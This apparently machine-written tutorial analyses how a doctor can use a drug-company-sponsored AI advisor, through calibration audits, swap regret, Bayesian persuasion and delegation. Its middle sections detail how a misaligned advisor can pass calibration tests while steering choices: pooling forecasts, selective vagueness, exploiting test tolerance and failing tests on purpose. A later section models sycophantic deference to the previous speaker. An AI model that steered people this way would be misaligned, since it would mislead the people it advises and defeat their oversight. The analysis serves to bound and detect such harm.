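# Making decisions with an imperfectly aligned AI advisor: calibration checks, conversation protocols and their guarantees

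## The decision, the advisor and what calibration means

An imperfectly aligned advisor is an AI system whose goals only partly match those of the person it advises on a decision. Consulting it can still be worthwhile because it has information the person lacks. Research on how to use such an advisor draws on forecasting, game theory and machine learning theory. Much of this research relies on the advisor's track record, meaning its past forecasts and what actually happened.

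One example illustrates most of the ideas. A doctor treats skin infections and has to choose a drug for each patient before the lab has identified the bacteria. The doctor can consult a predictive model. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic situation, in which the model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor notices things that nobody can easily type into a form, such as how a patient reacts to touch. So even a model that is more accurate on average will sometimes be wrong where the doctor is right. Suppose also that a drug company supplies the model and profits when the doctor prescribes one particular drug.

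### A gap in information and a gap in goals

The doctor and the model have different information and different goals, which are separate problems. Even if their goals were identical, the task would still be to combine two partial pictures of the same patient. *Learning and Incentives in Human–AI Collaboration*, a talk abstract from MIT CSAIL, starts with this cooperative case and then introduces a pharmaceutical company that prefers its own products. When the goals differ too, the doctor also has to consider whether the model's message is slanted toward the model's goals.

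The advisor's bias can be subtle. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers hypothetical medical language models that favour better treatments, other things being equal, but also favour their sponsor's drugs. The paper adds that the same kind of gap between the model's goals and the user's can arise without a sponsor, because training is imprecise and developers who aim for the user's goals may miss them. The size of the gap matters more to the doctor than its cause.

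Something close to the sponsored case has already happened with simpler software. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a vendor of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the firm admitted to taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Claims about thirteen other arrangements with drug companies remain allegations. The alerts followed preset criteria and were not an AI system. They also gave no probabilities, which leaves a doctor little to check afterwards compared with a forecast.

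### Outcomes, forecasts, actions and utilities

The *outcome* is the fact the doctor does not know when choosing a drug, here whether the bacteria are susceptible to the company's drug. A lab culture reveals it a few days later. The *forecast* is the probability of susceptibility that the advisor sends. The *action* is the doctor's choice between the company's drug and a standard drug. A *utility* is a number for how good an action is for one party, given the outcome. The table below uses illustrative numbers in which the company's drug works very well on susceptible bacteria and fails on resistant ones, while the standard drug gives a middling result either way.

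| Doctor's action | Doctor's utility if susceptible | Doctor's utility if resistant | Advisor's utility if susceptible | Advisor's utility if resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the company's drug | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribe the standard drug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The advisor's utility equals the doctor's minus 0.2 for a lost sale, so they agree about most patients. The *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility for someone who treats the forecast as the true probability. If the forecast is p, the company's drug has an expected utility of p for the doctor and the standard drug has 0.6, so the doctor's best response switches to the company's drug at 60%. The switch is at 40% under the advisor's utility. Between these thresholds, such as when a patient's true chance is 50%, the doctor does better with the standard drug and the company does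 better with its own.

The lab culture matters in this set-up because its result comes back whichever drug the doctor chose. If the outcome were instead "the patient recovered on the company's drug", the record would have no entries for patients who took the other drug. The protocols in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* also assume that both parties learn the outcome after every case, which is a real restriction in medicine.

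### Calibration, and why it makes trust safe

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases with a forecast of 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast value. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) write this as m = qn, where n is the number of cases with forecast q and m is the number of those cases in which the event happens. In probability notation, with p for the forecast and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the condition is E[y | p] = p. The calibrated record below covers 100 patients and shows what the doctor earned by best-responding to each forecast and what the other drug would have earned.

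| Forecast | Patients | Susceptible | Best response | Utility earned | Utility with the other drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 6 | Standard drug | 18 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Standard drug | 12 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | Company's drug | 21 | 18 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | Company's drug | 18 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 55 | | 69 | 46 |

Could the doctor, looking back, have done better with a simple rule such as "wherever I prescribed the company's drug, prescribe the standard one instead"? The most that any rule of this kind could have added, averaged over the cases, is the doctor's *swap regret*. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, define it with a function σ that replaces each action a with some action σ(a):

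swap regret = the maximum over σ of the average of U(σ(a), y) − U(a, y)

It is zero in the table. Replacing the company's drug with the standard one reduces 39 units to 30, and the reverse replacement reduces 30 to 16.

This holds whenever the forecasts are calibrated. Calibration means that a fraction q of the cases with forecast q had the event, so any action a earned on average q·U(a, 1) + (1 − q)·U(a, 0) in that group. The doctor maximised this same quantity when best-responding to q, so no other action could have earned more in the group. A swap rule only changes actions group by group, so it cannot gain overall. The argument does not depend on the advisor's motives or on the particular entries in the utility table.

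Now suppose the company's model sends 80% for every patient. The doctor prescribes the company's drug 100 times and earns 55. Prescribing the standard drug every time would have earned 60, so the swap regret is 0.05 per patient, and the doctor can calculate this from the record alone.

Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision-maker who trusts them has swap regret, whatever the decision. *U-Calibration* (2023) uses a simple example to show why miscalibration always hurts some decision-maker. Suppose a decision-maker chooses a number and loses the squared distance between that number and the outcome. Someone who trusts the forecasts will choose the forecast each time, and would gain by replacing every miscalibrated one with the true frequency. The equivalence also holds approximately. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream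 Agents* (2024) explains that low calibration error implies low swap regret for all users of the forecasts, and vice versa, though the error is measured somewhat differently in each direction.

A particular doctor may not need full calibration. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the numbers wouldn't change what they do. Decision calibration is a weaker condition that makes use of the fact that some errors don't affect decisions. Hu and Wu add that after enough cases a user would learn what such a forecaster's numbers mean, and could correct for steady miscalibration by translating them.

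A language model's stated probabilities are not necessarily calibrated. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents with different views of the same maze exchange messages before choosing a move. The probabilities that the models wrote in text were often no more useful than naming a move. Correcting those probabilities afterwards consistently improved the joint decisions across the models tested.

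Zero swap regret rules out only those swaps that depend solely on the action taken, and this limit matters for the doctor in particular. Suppose that 10 of the 30 patients with a 70% forecast flinched at a light touch, and that only 4 of those 10 had susceptible bacteria, against 17 of the other 20. The forecast is still calibrated, because 21 of the 30 patients had susceptible bacteria. But the doctor could have earned 6 units from the ten flinching patients by giving them the standard drug, instead of the 4 earned with the company's drug. Plain calibration does not prevent this loss, but cross-calibration, which must hold even after splitting the cases by the other party's forecast, gives some protection.

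### What an audit can and cannot show

An *audit* is a test that uses only the record of messages, actions and outcomes. A doctor can therefore run one even if the supplier won't share the model's weights or training data. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a decision-maker who knows nothing about how outcomes arise and runs such a test before each decision. For each forecast value, the test measures the distance between the forecast and the observed frequency of outcomes after that forecast, weights it by how often the forecast was made, and adds up the results. If the total is within a set tolerance, the decision-maker trusts the next forecast. The tolerance is needed because even honest forecasts miss by chance in a short record.

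Their example is ten days of weather in which the true chance of rain is always either 80% or 20%. A forecaster who announces 100% and 0% fails the test. The truthful forecaster passes, and so does one who announces only 60% and 40%, mixing the two kinds of days so that each number matches how often it rains when that number is announced. Calibration requires forecasts to be right on average for each value sent, but not to be as informative as the forecaster could make them. In the extreme, a model that sends 55% for all 100 of the doctor's patients is perfectly calibrated. The doctor then always prescribes the standard drug and has zero swap regret, but earns 60 units, nine fewer than with the full table.

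An advisor with a stake in the decision can exploit this freedom. Suppose it sends the same forecast for the 20 patients at 50% and the 30 patients at 70%. Of these 50 patients, 31 have susceptible bacteria, so the calibrated forecast is 62%, just above the doctor's threshold. The doctor then prescribes the company's drug to 70 patients, up from 50. The doctor's total utility falls from 69 to 67, and the advisor's rises from 59 to 61. The record passes any calibration test, and no swap would have helped the doctor, because prescribing the company's drug to those 70 patients earned 49 units and the standard drug would have earned 42.

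The doctor could not use these records to distinguish this advisor from a perfectly loyal one that lacked the data to separate the two groups. Both advisors would produce identical records, which don't show motives or withheld knowledge. A clean record does not even establish that the advisor knows any medicine. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the underlying process can achieve calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts at random in a way that depends on past forecasts and outcomes. A passing audit does support the narrower but useful conclusion that a doctor who takes the forecasts at face value could not do better by consistently switching drugs.

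### Why not assume rationality instead?

An older line of theory assumes that both parties reason perfectly, and so does without audits. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence), and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In Aumann's example, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. This inference requires each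 to know exactly how the other turns evidence into a probability, which a doctor and a neural network do not know about each other. They also have no common prior, and computing exact updates may be intractable for either of them. Aumann remarked that even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each other of systematic errors. His theorem also left open how long the exchange must last and whether anyone could carry out the computations, questions that Aaronson later took up in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Calibration is a much weaker requirement. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior is automatically calibrated, but a model with no prior can be calibrated too, which is why the newer agreement protocols build on calibration.

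Someone setting up the doctor's consultation would first estimate how much the company's stake in its drug could harm patients. They would then choose a calibration condition strong enough for the decision and check it against past cases. After that, it makes sense to have the doctor and the model exchange forecasts until they agree, and to ask when that agreement reflects all of their combined information. If rival companies offer models too, the doctor may be able to set their biases against one another. Some harm will remain possible, so the set-up also needs to limit the damage bad advice can do. The outcome will still depend on how well doctors use good advice.

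## Estimating how much a difference in goals can cost

A doctor who knows roughly how much the drug company's goals differ from the patients' interests can calculate an upper bound on the resulting harm before seeing any forecasts. This bound is easiest to derive when the advisor chooses the drug directly.

### A ceiling for an advisor that picks the drug

Write U(a, y) for the doctor's utility from action a when the outcome is y, and V(a, y) for the advisor's. Suppose the two never differ by more than some amount η (the Greek letter eta), whatever the action and the outcome. The advisor picks b, the action with the highest expected V given what it knows. Let a* be the action with the highest expected U on the same information, which is what a perfectly loyal advisor would pick. Then:

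E[U(b)] ≥ E[V(b)] − η ≥ E[V(a*)] − η ≥ E[U(a*)] − 2η

The first and last steps hold because U and V differ by at most η, and the middle step holds because b has at least as high an expected V as a*. So the doctor does at most 2η worse per patient than with a loyal advisor that knows the same things.

In the skin infection example, the advisor's utility equals the doctor's for the company's drug and is 0.2 lower for the standard drug, so η is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4. They disagree only when the chance of susceptibility is between 40% and 60%. The doctor loses most near 40%, where the company's drug has a utility of 0.4 for the doctor and the standard drug 0.6. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.2, half the ceiling.

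The ceiling came out too high because η also includes differences that don't affect any choice. Adding the same number to all of the advisor's utilities leaves its choices unchanged. Adding 0.1 gives the advisor 1.1 or 0.1 for the company's drug and 0.5 for the standard drug, so each utility now differs from the doctor's by 0.1. The ceiling falls to 0.2, which is exactly the worst case. Multiplying all of the advisor's utilities by the same positive number also leaves its choices unchanged, which helps when the company's stake is in dollars. The doctor should use the smallest η these adjustments allow.

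The average loss can be much smaller than the worst case. In the doctor's record of 100 patients, only the 20 with a 50% chance fall between the two thresholds. If the advisor could choose, it would give them the company's drug, and the doctor would lose 2 units in total, or an average of 0.02 per patient.

The doctor can't determine η from forecasts and outcomes, and has to estimate it from something else, such as the company's profit per prescription. This is harder when the gap is an unintended result of imprecise training. Also, the expectations in the chain use the advisor's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the doctor can lose more than 2η for reasons unrelated to goals.

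The same inequalities apply to an advisor that only sends forecasts, provided it could have reported truthfully and does at least as well on average by reporting the way it chose. Let b now stand for the actions the doctor takes after the advisor's chosen forecasts, and a* for the actions the doctor would take after truthful ones. The doctor's average loss is again at most 2η. This bound is useful when η is small, but η may be large for an advisor that gains only from sales.

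### How a calibrated advisor can still steer the doctor

A different drug works in 30% of patients. Prescribing it is worth +1 to the doctor if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The advisor gets 1 for every prescription and 0 otherwise. Shifting or rescaling the advisor's utilities cannot bring η below 1, so the ceiling is 2. The inequalities are no help here because 2 is also the full difference between the doctor's best and worst results.

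Suppose the advisor knows exactly which patients the drug would help, and a later lab test shows this for every patient, treated or not. The doctor believes the advisor's forecasts and prescribes the drug when the forecast chance that it will help is at least 50%. The table compares two ways the advisor could report on 100 patients.

| Way of reporting | Forecast | Patients | Drug works | Doctor's choice | Doctor's gain |
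|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100% | 30 | 30 | Prescribe | 30 |
| Truthful | 0% | 70 | 0 | Withhold | 0 |
| Slanted | 50% | 60 | 30 | Prescribe | 0 |
| Slanted | 0% | 40 | 0 | Withhold | 0 |

The slanted advisor mixes all 30 successes with 30 of the failures and reports 50% for all 60. Both of its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The doctor prescribes twice as often as they should and gains 0 per patient instead of 0.3. The tie-breaking rule hardly matters, because if the doctor required more than 50%, the advisor could mix in 28 failures instead of 30 and report about 52%.

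A calibrated advisor can get the drug prescribed to at most 60 patients. The doctor prescribes only when the forecast is at least 50%, so calibration requires the drug to work in at least half of the patients who receive it, and it would work in only 30 patients overall.

Without an advisor, the doctor would withhold the drug from everyone and also gain 0. So the slanted advisor has taken the entire value of its information for the company, but it has not left the doctor worse off than with no advice. With any calibrated advisor, the doctor does at least as well as by treating all patients alike, because zero swap regret means the doctor could not gain by replacing every action with one fixed action. A doctor with observations of their own might do better than that without any advice, so the guarantee does not ensure that following the advisor leaves them no worse off.

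Economists call this kind of steering Bayesian persuasion, after *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), whose example has the same numbers. A prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants just verdicts, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can design any investigation but must report its result honestly. The best design for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Such a result leaves the judge at even odds, so the judge convicts. A fully rational judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

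A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the advisor's payoff on the vertical axis shows where the 60% comes from. The payoff is 0 for forecasts below 50% and 1 for forecasts of 50% or more. If the advisor sent 30% for every patient, its payoff would be 0. If it splits the patients between two forecasts that average 30%, its average payoff is the height at 30% of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The line from 0% to 50% has a height of 0.6 there, and no other split gives a higher payoff. The advisor can gain by splitting or pooling in this way when the payoff graph has a step or bends upwards, as it usually does when the other party acts only past some threshold.

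### Passing the test year after year

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance, and the judge knows how it works. An AI supplier might not commit to anything in advance, and the doctor may not know how the model turns data into forecasts. Jain and Perchet asked what an informed advisor can gain if the only check on it is a calibration test of its past forecasts before every decision.

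They found that the advisor's highest possible long-run average payoff equals its payoff from Bayesian persuasion, in which it commits in advance to a rule for what to report. In the long run, a pattern of forecasts passes the calibration test exactly when it can be produced by pooling truthful forecasts and announcing the average of each pool (a mean-preserving contraction). The advisor can therefore choose the pooling that suits it best and apply it to every case.

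The theorem assumes that the statistical pattern behind the outcomes stays the same over time and that long-run averages converge. The test's tolerance must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that honest forecasters rarely fail. The penalty for failing must also be large. Otherwise the advisor might sometimes fail on purpose, because this can give it a more favourable mix of cases in the periods when the doctor does listen. Jain and Perchet show that any such gain is at most proportional to how often the advisor fails, so a large enough penalty outweighs it. For a drug company, the penalty could be that the doctor ignores the model until its record recovers. The theorem doesn't describe the company's behaviour if the company wouldn't much mind being ignored.

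An advisor may also prefer vagueness for reasons other than sales. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but users spend more time on the platform when forecasts leave them unsure. For some weightings of the two aims, the calibrated policy that serves the platform best is to announce 15% or 85% instead. On a 5% day it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and on a 95% day it does the reverse.

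Jain and Perchet show that it can be worse for the doctor to drop the test and learn from experience, picking whichever drug has done best so far after each message. In their counterexample the advisor has two messages, "low" and "high". For the first half of the time it sends "low" when the chance of the event is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, and then it swaps them. The receiver goes by cumulative results, so it adjusts slowly, and for most of the second half it takes actions that suit the advisor but don't fit the true chances. The advisor averages about 2.55 per period, against at most 2 under the calibration test. If the messages had been numerical forecasts of 20% and 80%, the advisor would have failed the test after the swap, because the frequency of the event after a 20% forecast would have drifted towards 50%.

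Jain and Perchet's informed advisor knows the true probabilities, which no real model does. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, showed that an advisor can learn to persuade from past data alone. They require only decision calibration, which means that forecasts are unbiased among the cases where they lead to the same best response. Their training algorithm is a game in which one part picks the predictor that best serves the advisor's utility and the other raises the penalty on whichever calibration requirement that predictor violates most. The number of past cases needed does not depend on the number of possible patient descriptions. With a single receiver, the trained advisor does about as well as one that knows the full distribution and chooses from the same class of predictors.

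Tang and colleagues envisage public-spirited uses, such as an agency using climate forecasts to encourage farmers to plant a better mix of crops. But the algorithm accepts any utility for the sender, including a drug company's. Whatever the sender's utility, if the decision calibration error is at most ε, the receivers' swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L measures how steeply utility changes with the outcome. For the doctor with two antibiotics, L is 1, so if the error is 0.01, the swap regret is at most 0.04 per patient.

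Any real calibration test tolerates some error, and an advisor can exploit that tolerance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) worked out the best way to do so for an advisor whose payoff depends only on the forecast it sends. The optimal forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and perfectly calibrated in between. They also gave an algorithm that finds the exact optimum in reasonable time for the most common measure of calibration error, the average distance between forecasts and observed frequencies.

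With the 30% drug, even a small tolerance in the test can leave the doctor worse off than having no advisor. Suppose the test allows an average error of 0.05. The advisor can then report 50% for 70 of every 100 patients, although the drug helps only 30 of those 70, or 43%. The error is 7 percentage points on 70% of the patients, which averages 0.05 over all of them. The doctor prescribes 70 times and ends up with −10 units. In this example, each extra 0.01 of tolerance lets the advisor get the drug prescribed to two more patients in every hundred, and the doctor loses one unit on each.

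A pattern like this does not prove that the supplier meant to mislead. Feng and Tang point out that ordinary neural networks tend to be similarly miscalibrated at the extremes, and they suggest that the loss functions used in training serve as the advisor's utility.

### When partial alignment is good enough to delegate

So far the doctor has compared a biased advisor with a loyal one. In practice the alternative may be no advisor, and then the doctor has to weigh the bias against what the advisor knows. Without the company's model, the doctor treating 100 skin infections knows only that 55% of patients have susceptible bacteria, gives everyone the standard drug and earns 60 units. Letting the biased model choose would earn 67, so delegating to it is well worth it, even though a loyal model would earn 69.

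Letting the model choose would be a mistake in a different clinic. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients had a 50% chance and the other 20 had a 20% chance. The model would give the company's drug to the 80, and the doctor would get 52 units instead of 60. The model, its knowledge and its bias are the same in both clinics. If the model had sent calibrated forecasts and left the choice to the doctor, the total could not have fallen below 60.

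In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this difference. They ask when a person should hand decisions to an agent, given uncertainty about how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to. They distinguish *universal* delegation, where the person would hand over any decision, from *context-specific* delegation, where the person expects to gain overall from handing over the decisions likely to come up.

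Universal delegation is extremely demanding. Even with identical values, it requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, the person must then also expect X to be at least t. That is, E[X | agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every threshold t. When values may differ as well, the agent must also prefer action a to action b whenever the person would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. The company's model fails this condition for any patient with a 50% chance, so the doctor should not trust it with every possible decision.

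Restricting the decisions makes the requirement much weaker. One of their examples is a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, offered at an unknown price. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and the person thinks it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. The person should let the agent decide whatever the price turns out to be, because its choices are never worse than those the person would make without its forecast, and are sometimes better. They still disagree about some bets. If the agent says 60% and the price is 90 cents, the agent declines but the person, having heard the forecast, would accept.

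For decisions that vary, Herrmann and colleagues suggest averaging the cost of wrong choices over the problems the person expects to face, and delegating if the agent's average is lower. Their examples show that the result can be close. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, and Alice would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob gets to rule out one value that isn't in the box, but his own payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Going through all twelve cases, Alice would average about 1.92 through Bob, so she should just about keep the decision. (The paper makes Bob look worse than this through an error of addition, which doesn't change the verdict.)

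In a second example, the paper's scores favour hiring Bob even though Alice would do better to leave the box shut. The box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, Bob is cautious, and he charges $50. His choices are worth only about $10 to $23 to Alice before the fee, depending on how he breaks a tie, whereas leaving the box shut costs her nothing. Comparing expected payoffs directly, fees included, is a useful check on any scoring rule.

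An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its knowledge or values. For example, a hospital system that can order tests or book operations has more reach than one that can only name a drug. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes worth 0.67 on average, and Bob, who thinks exactly as she does, has access to five worth 1.9. Alice gains by delegating to Bob even if he keeps a fee of 1, because she still gets 0.9. Delegating can also leave her worse off, since an agent with more options may have access to worse ones.

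The framework assumes that both parties maximise expected utility with coherent probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks rarely do this and present the results as a benchmark. An earlier, longer version, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), also considers learning by trial and error whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations, the learner settled on the better choice, but the method suits only low-stakes, repeatable decisions because it requires learning from real outcomes.

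Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a single yes-or-no decision in which a principal sees an algorithm's public prediction and can either act on it or hand the decision to an agent with private information. Xu finds that handing over is best exactly when the principal would make the same choice as the agent after seeing the agent's information. By this standard, the doctor could hand over patients whose true chance is below 40% or above 60%, and would keep the rest. Delegation can also be partial, and Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study how to limit it when nobody knows whether the AI is aligned.

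### When different preferences help

In all these cases a difference in goals does harm, which the advisor's knowledge may or may not outweigh. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) identifies situations in which the difference itself is useful. Its algorithm picks a shortlist instead of giving a forecast, and a person who sometimes misjudges the options chooses from it.

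The paper's opening example has three driving routes, of which only the first has any value to Alice. On her own, she picks the first route 90% of the time and mistakes the second for the best one the other 10%. A map application that ranks the routes differently shows her only the first and third. She never confuses those two, so she picks the right route every time. A shortlist that matched her own ranking would have kept the first and second routes, which she sometimes confuses.

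The general result compares two algorithms that are identical except that one swaps two items relative to the person's true ranking. The swap always helps if they are the two items the person values least, and always hurts if one of them is the person's favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the best algorithm puts it first and lists everything else in reverse order, so the favourite tends to appear next to options nobody would mistake for it.

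For swaps in the middle of the ranking, whether misalignment helps or hurts depends on the person and the stakes. Under two standard models of noisy ranking, Song and colleagues found that it helps if some other option is far more valuable than both swapped items, the person is reasonably accurate, and the swapped items are clearly apart in the person's ranking (or, in one of the models, in value). One of their examples that meets these conditions has options worth 100, 2, 1 and 1. Misalignment hurts if both swapped items are near the top or if the person is very inaccurate.

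A sponsored model is likely to fail these conditions. If the company's drug displaces the best drug for the patient, the swap involves the doctor's favourite and always does harm. A model that kept the best drug at the top but ranked the poor ones oddly could help if the doctor reliably recognises a poor drug on the list. These results come from theory and simulation, and the theoretical model assumes an algorithm that has fixed preferences and does not adjust its output to steer anyone.

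One model usually serves many doctors, whose patients and priorities differ. Song and colleagues also ask when a shortlist leaves every type of user better off than they would be working alone. Maximising the average benefit may not achieve this. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the algorithm with the highest average benefit serves the majority and harms the rest. Adding a little randomness to the shortlist can sometimes fix this, because users who dislike an unexpected item can usually ignore it, while those who need it gain a lot.

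### Biased forecasts and selective vagueness

Calibration limits the bias in the advisor's forecasts to the small amount the test tolerates, but the advisor can still be selectively vague by giving the same forecast to patients whom the doctor would otherwise have treated differently. The advisor has a reason to do this whenever its threshold for prescribing differs from the doctor's. Recovering the lost detail requires another mechanism, such as a test designed to expose vagueness or the competition between differently biased advisors that Collina and colleagues study.

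The doctor can still estimate the most that could be lost to vagueness. One upper limit is 2η, which is 0.2 per patient for the skin infections. A second follows from the guarantee that a doctor who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well as by treating everyone alike. The loss from vagueness therefore cannot exceed the value of the advisor's information, which is at most the value of knowing every lab result in advance. With all 100 results, the doctor would get 55 units from the susceptible patients and 27 from the others, a total of 82, compared with 60 for giving everyone the standard drug. The second limit is therefore 0.22 per patient, slightly higher than the first. For the drug that works in 30% of patients, the two limits are 2 and 0.3, so the second is more useful. The doctor can calculate it from their own utilities and the overall success rate, without knowing anything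 about the company's motives.

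## Choosing which calibration condition to require

Stronger versions of calibration can detect some of an advisor's selective vagueness, but they take more cases to check. Every version sorts past cases into groups and requires the average forecast in each group to equal the fraction of that group's cases in which the event happened. The versions differ only in how they define the groups.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains calibration by comparing real results with simulated ones. The simulation replaces each past patient's real lab result with a coin toss weighted by the forecast, so that a 70% forecast gives "susceptible" 70% of the time. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of forecasts and simulated results have the same distribution as the pairs of forecasts and real results. Finer groups give an auditor more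 ways to tell simulated results from real ones.

### Conditions on the advisor's own forecasts

For a single known decision, the least demanding condition is decision calibration, which groups cases by the action that the forecast leads to. Write p for the forecast, y for the outcome and a(p) for the best response. For every action a, the condition is:

E[(p − y) · 1{a(p) = a}] = 0

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A choice between two drugs needs only two groups.

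Suppose the model forecasts 70% for 30 patients and 90% for another 20, and the lab finds susceptible bacteria in 26 of the first group and 13 of the second. The true frequencies are 87% and 65%, so both forecasts are badly off. But the doctor gives all 50 patients the company's drug, and the model passes because the forecasts imply 39 susceptible patients in total and the lab finds 39. The doctor correctly expected 39 units of utility from the company's drug and 30 from the standard one. The company's drug looked better for each patient, so it was also better on average, and the doctor has no swap regret.

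*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration to guarantee that decision-makers have no regret about trusting the forecasts and can work out their average loss in advance. The second guarantee is useful when outcomes arrive late or never, and it makes the condition stricter than zero swap regret. For example, Hu and Wu's weather forecaster says 40% when the true frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% has no regret about trusting this forecaster. But they expect to choose correctly 60% of the time and actually do so 80% of the time, so the forecaster fails decision calibration. The group-by-group formula above, which *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) also uses, is slightly stronger than the original definition.

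Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Their neural network was about 90% accurate, yet the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied. The correction algorithm searches for the division of the forecasts with the largest bias, shifts the forecasts in each part by that part's average error, and repeats. After correction, the expected losses almost matched the actual ones. In further tests with randomly generated losses, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was estimating their losses more accurately.

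A decision-calibrated model can mislead someone facing a different decision. Suppose a second doctor has an alternative drug worth 0.8 units whichever bacteria the patient has, so this doctor uses the company's drug only when the forecast is at least 80%. Given the same 50 forecasts, the doctor prescribes the company's drug to the 20 patients at 90% and earns 13 units, when the alternative would have earned 16. The 30 patients at 70% get the alternative, which earns 24 units, when the company's drug would have earned 26. Swapping the two drugs would have earned 5 more units in total, so the swap regret is 5 units, or 0.1 per patient.

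Plain calibration, E[y | p] = p, rules this out for every decision-maker at once. It needs one group for each forecast value, so 11 groups if the model forecasts a yes-or-no outcome in steps of 10%. The number grows quickly with more outcomes. If the model gives a probability for each bacterium that might be responsible, again in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 possible forecasts for five bacteria and 92,378 for ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest requiring decision calibration for every decision with at most K actions. This is much easier to check, and it becomes equivalent to plain calibration only when K has no limit.

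For any one of those decisions, stopping there loses nothing. In the example, the model could replace 70% and 90% with 78% for all 50 patients, which would make the forecasts fully calibrated without changing the first doctor's choices.

### Splitting the cases by the doctor's forecast

Neither condition makes any use of what the doctor knows. Cross-calibration does, by grouping cases according to both parties' forecasts. If q is the doctor's forecast, the advisor's forecast p must satisfy:

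E[y | p, q] = p

With 11 possible values for each forecast, there are 121 groups. The following record of 200 patients shows what the extra groups can reveal.

| Doctor's own forecast | Patients | Advisor's forecast | Susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60% | 90 |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 200 | 60% | 120 |

The advisor is calibrated, because 120 out of 200 is 60%. It fails cross-calibration by 30 percentage points in each row, and plain calibration misses this because the two errors cancel when the rows are combined. The advisor's prediction leaves out what the doctor knows. At exactly 60%, the two drugs look equally good to a doctor who relies on the advisor alone, and giving either one to everyone would earn 120 units. Using the company's drug for the first row and the standard drug for the second would earn 90 + 60 = 150 units, or 0.15 more per patient.

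The timing of the advisor's forecast matters. If the advisor sent it before receiving the doctor's, 60% may have been the best it could do. If it already had the doctor's forecast, it should have sent 90% or 30%.

An advisor can also fail by deferring too much. Shi and colleagues model a language model that shifts its report towards whatever the previous speaker said:

reported forecast = 1/2 + c · (honest forecast − 1/2) + λ · (previous forecast − 1/2)

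The number c makes the report over- or underconfident, and λ measures how much the model defers to the doctor. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the model reports 60% if the doctor says 70% and the honest forecast is 50%. It also reports 60% if the doctor says 30% and the honest forecast is 70%. When the two situations are equally common, 60% of these patients have susceptible bacteria, so the model passes a plain calibration check, but a cross-calibration check shows an error of 10 points in each situation.

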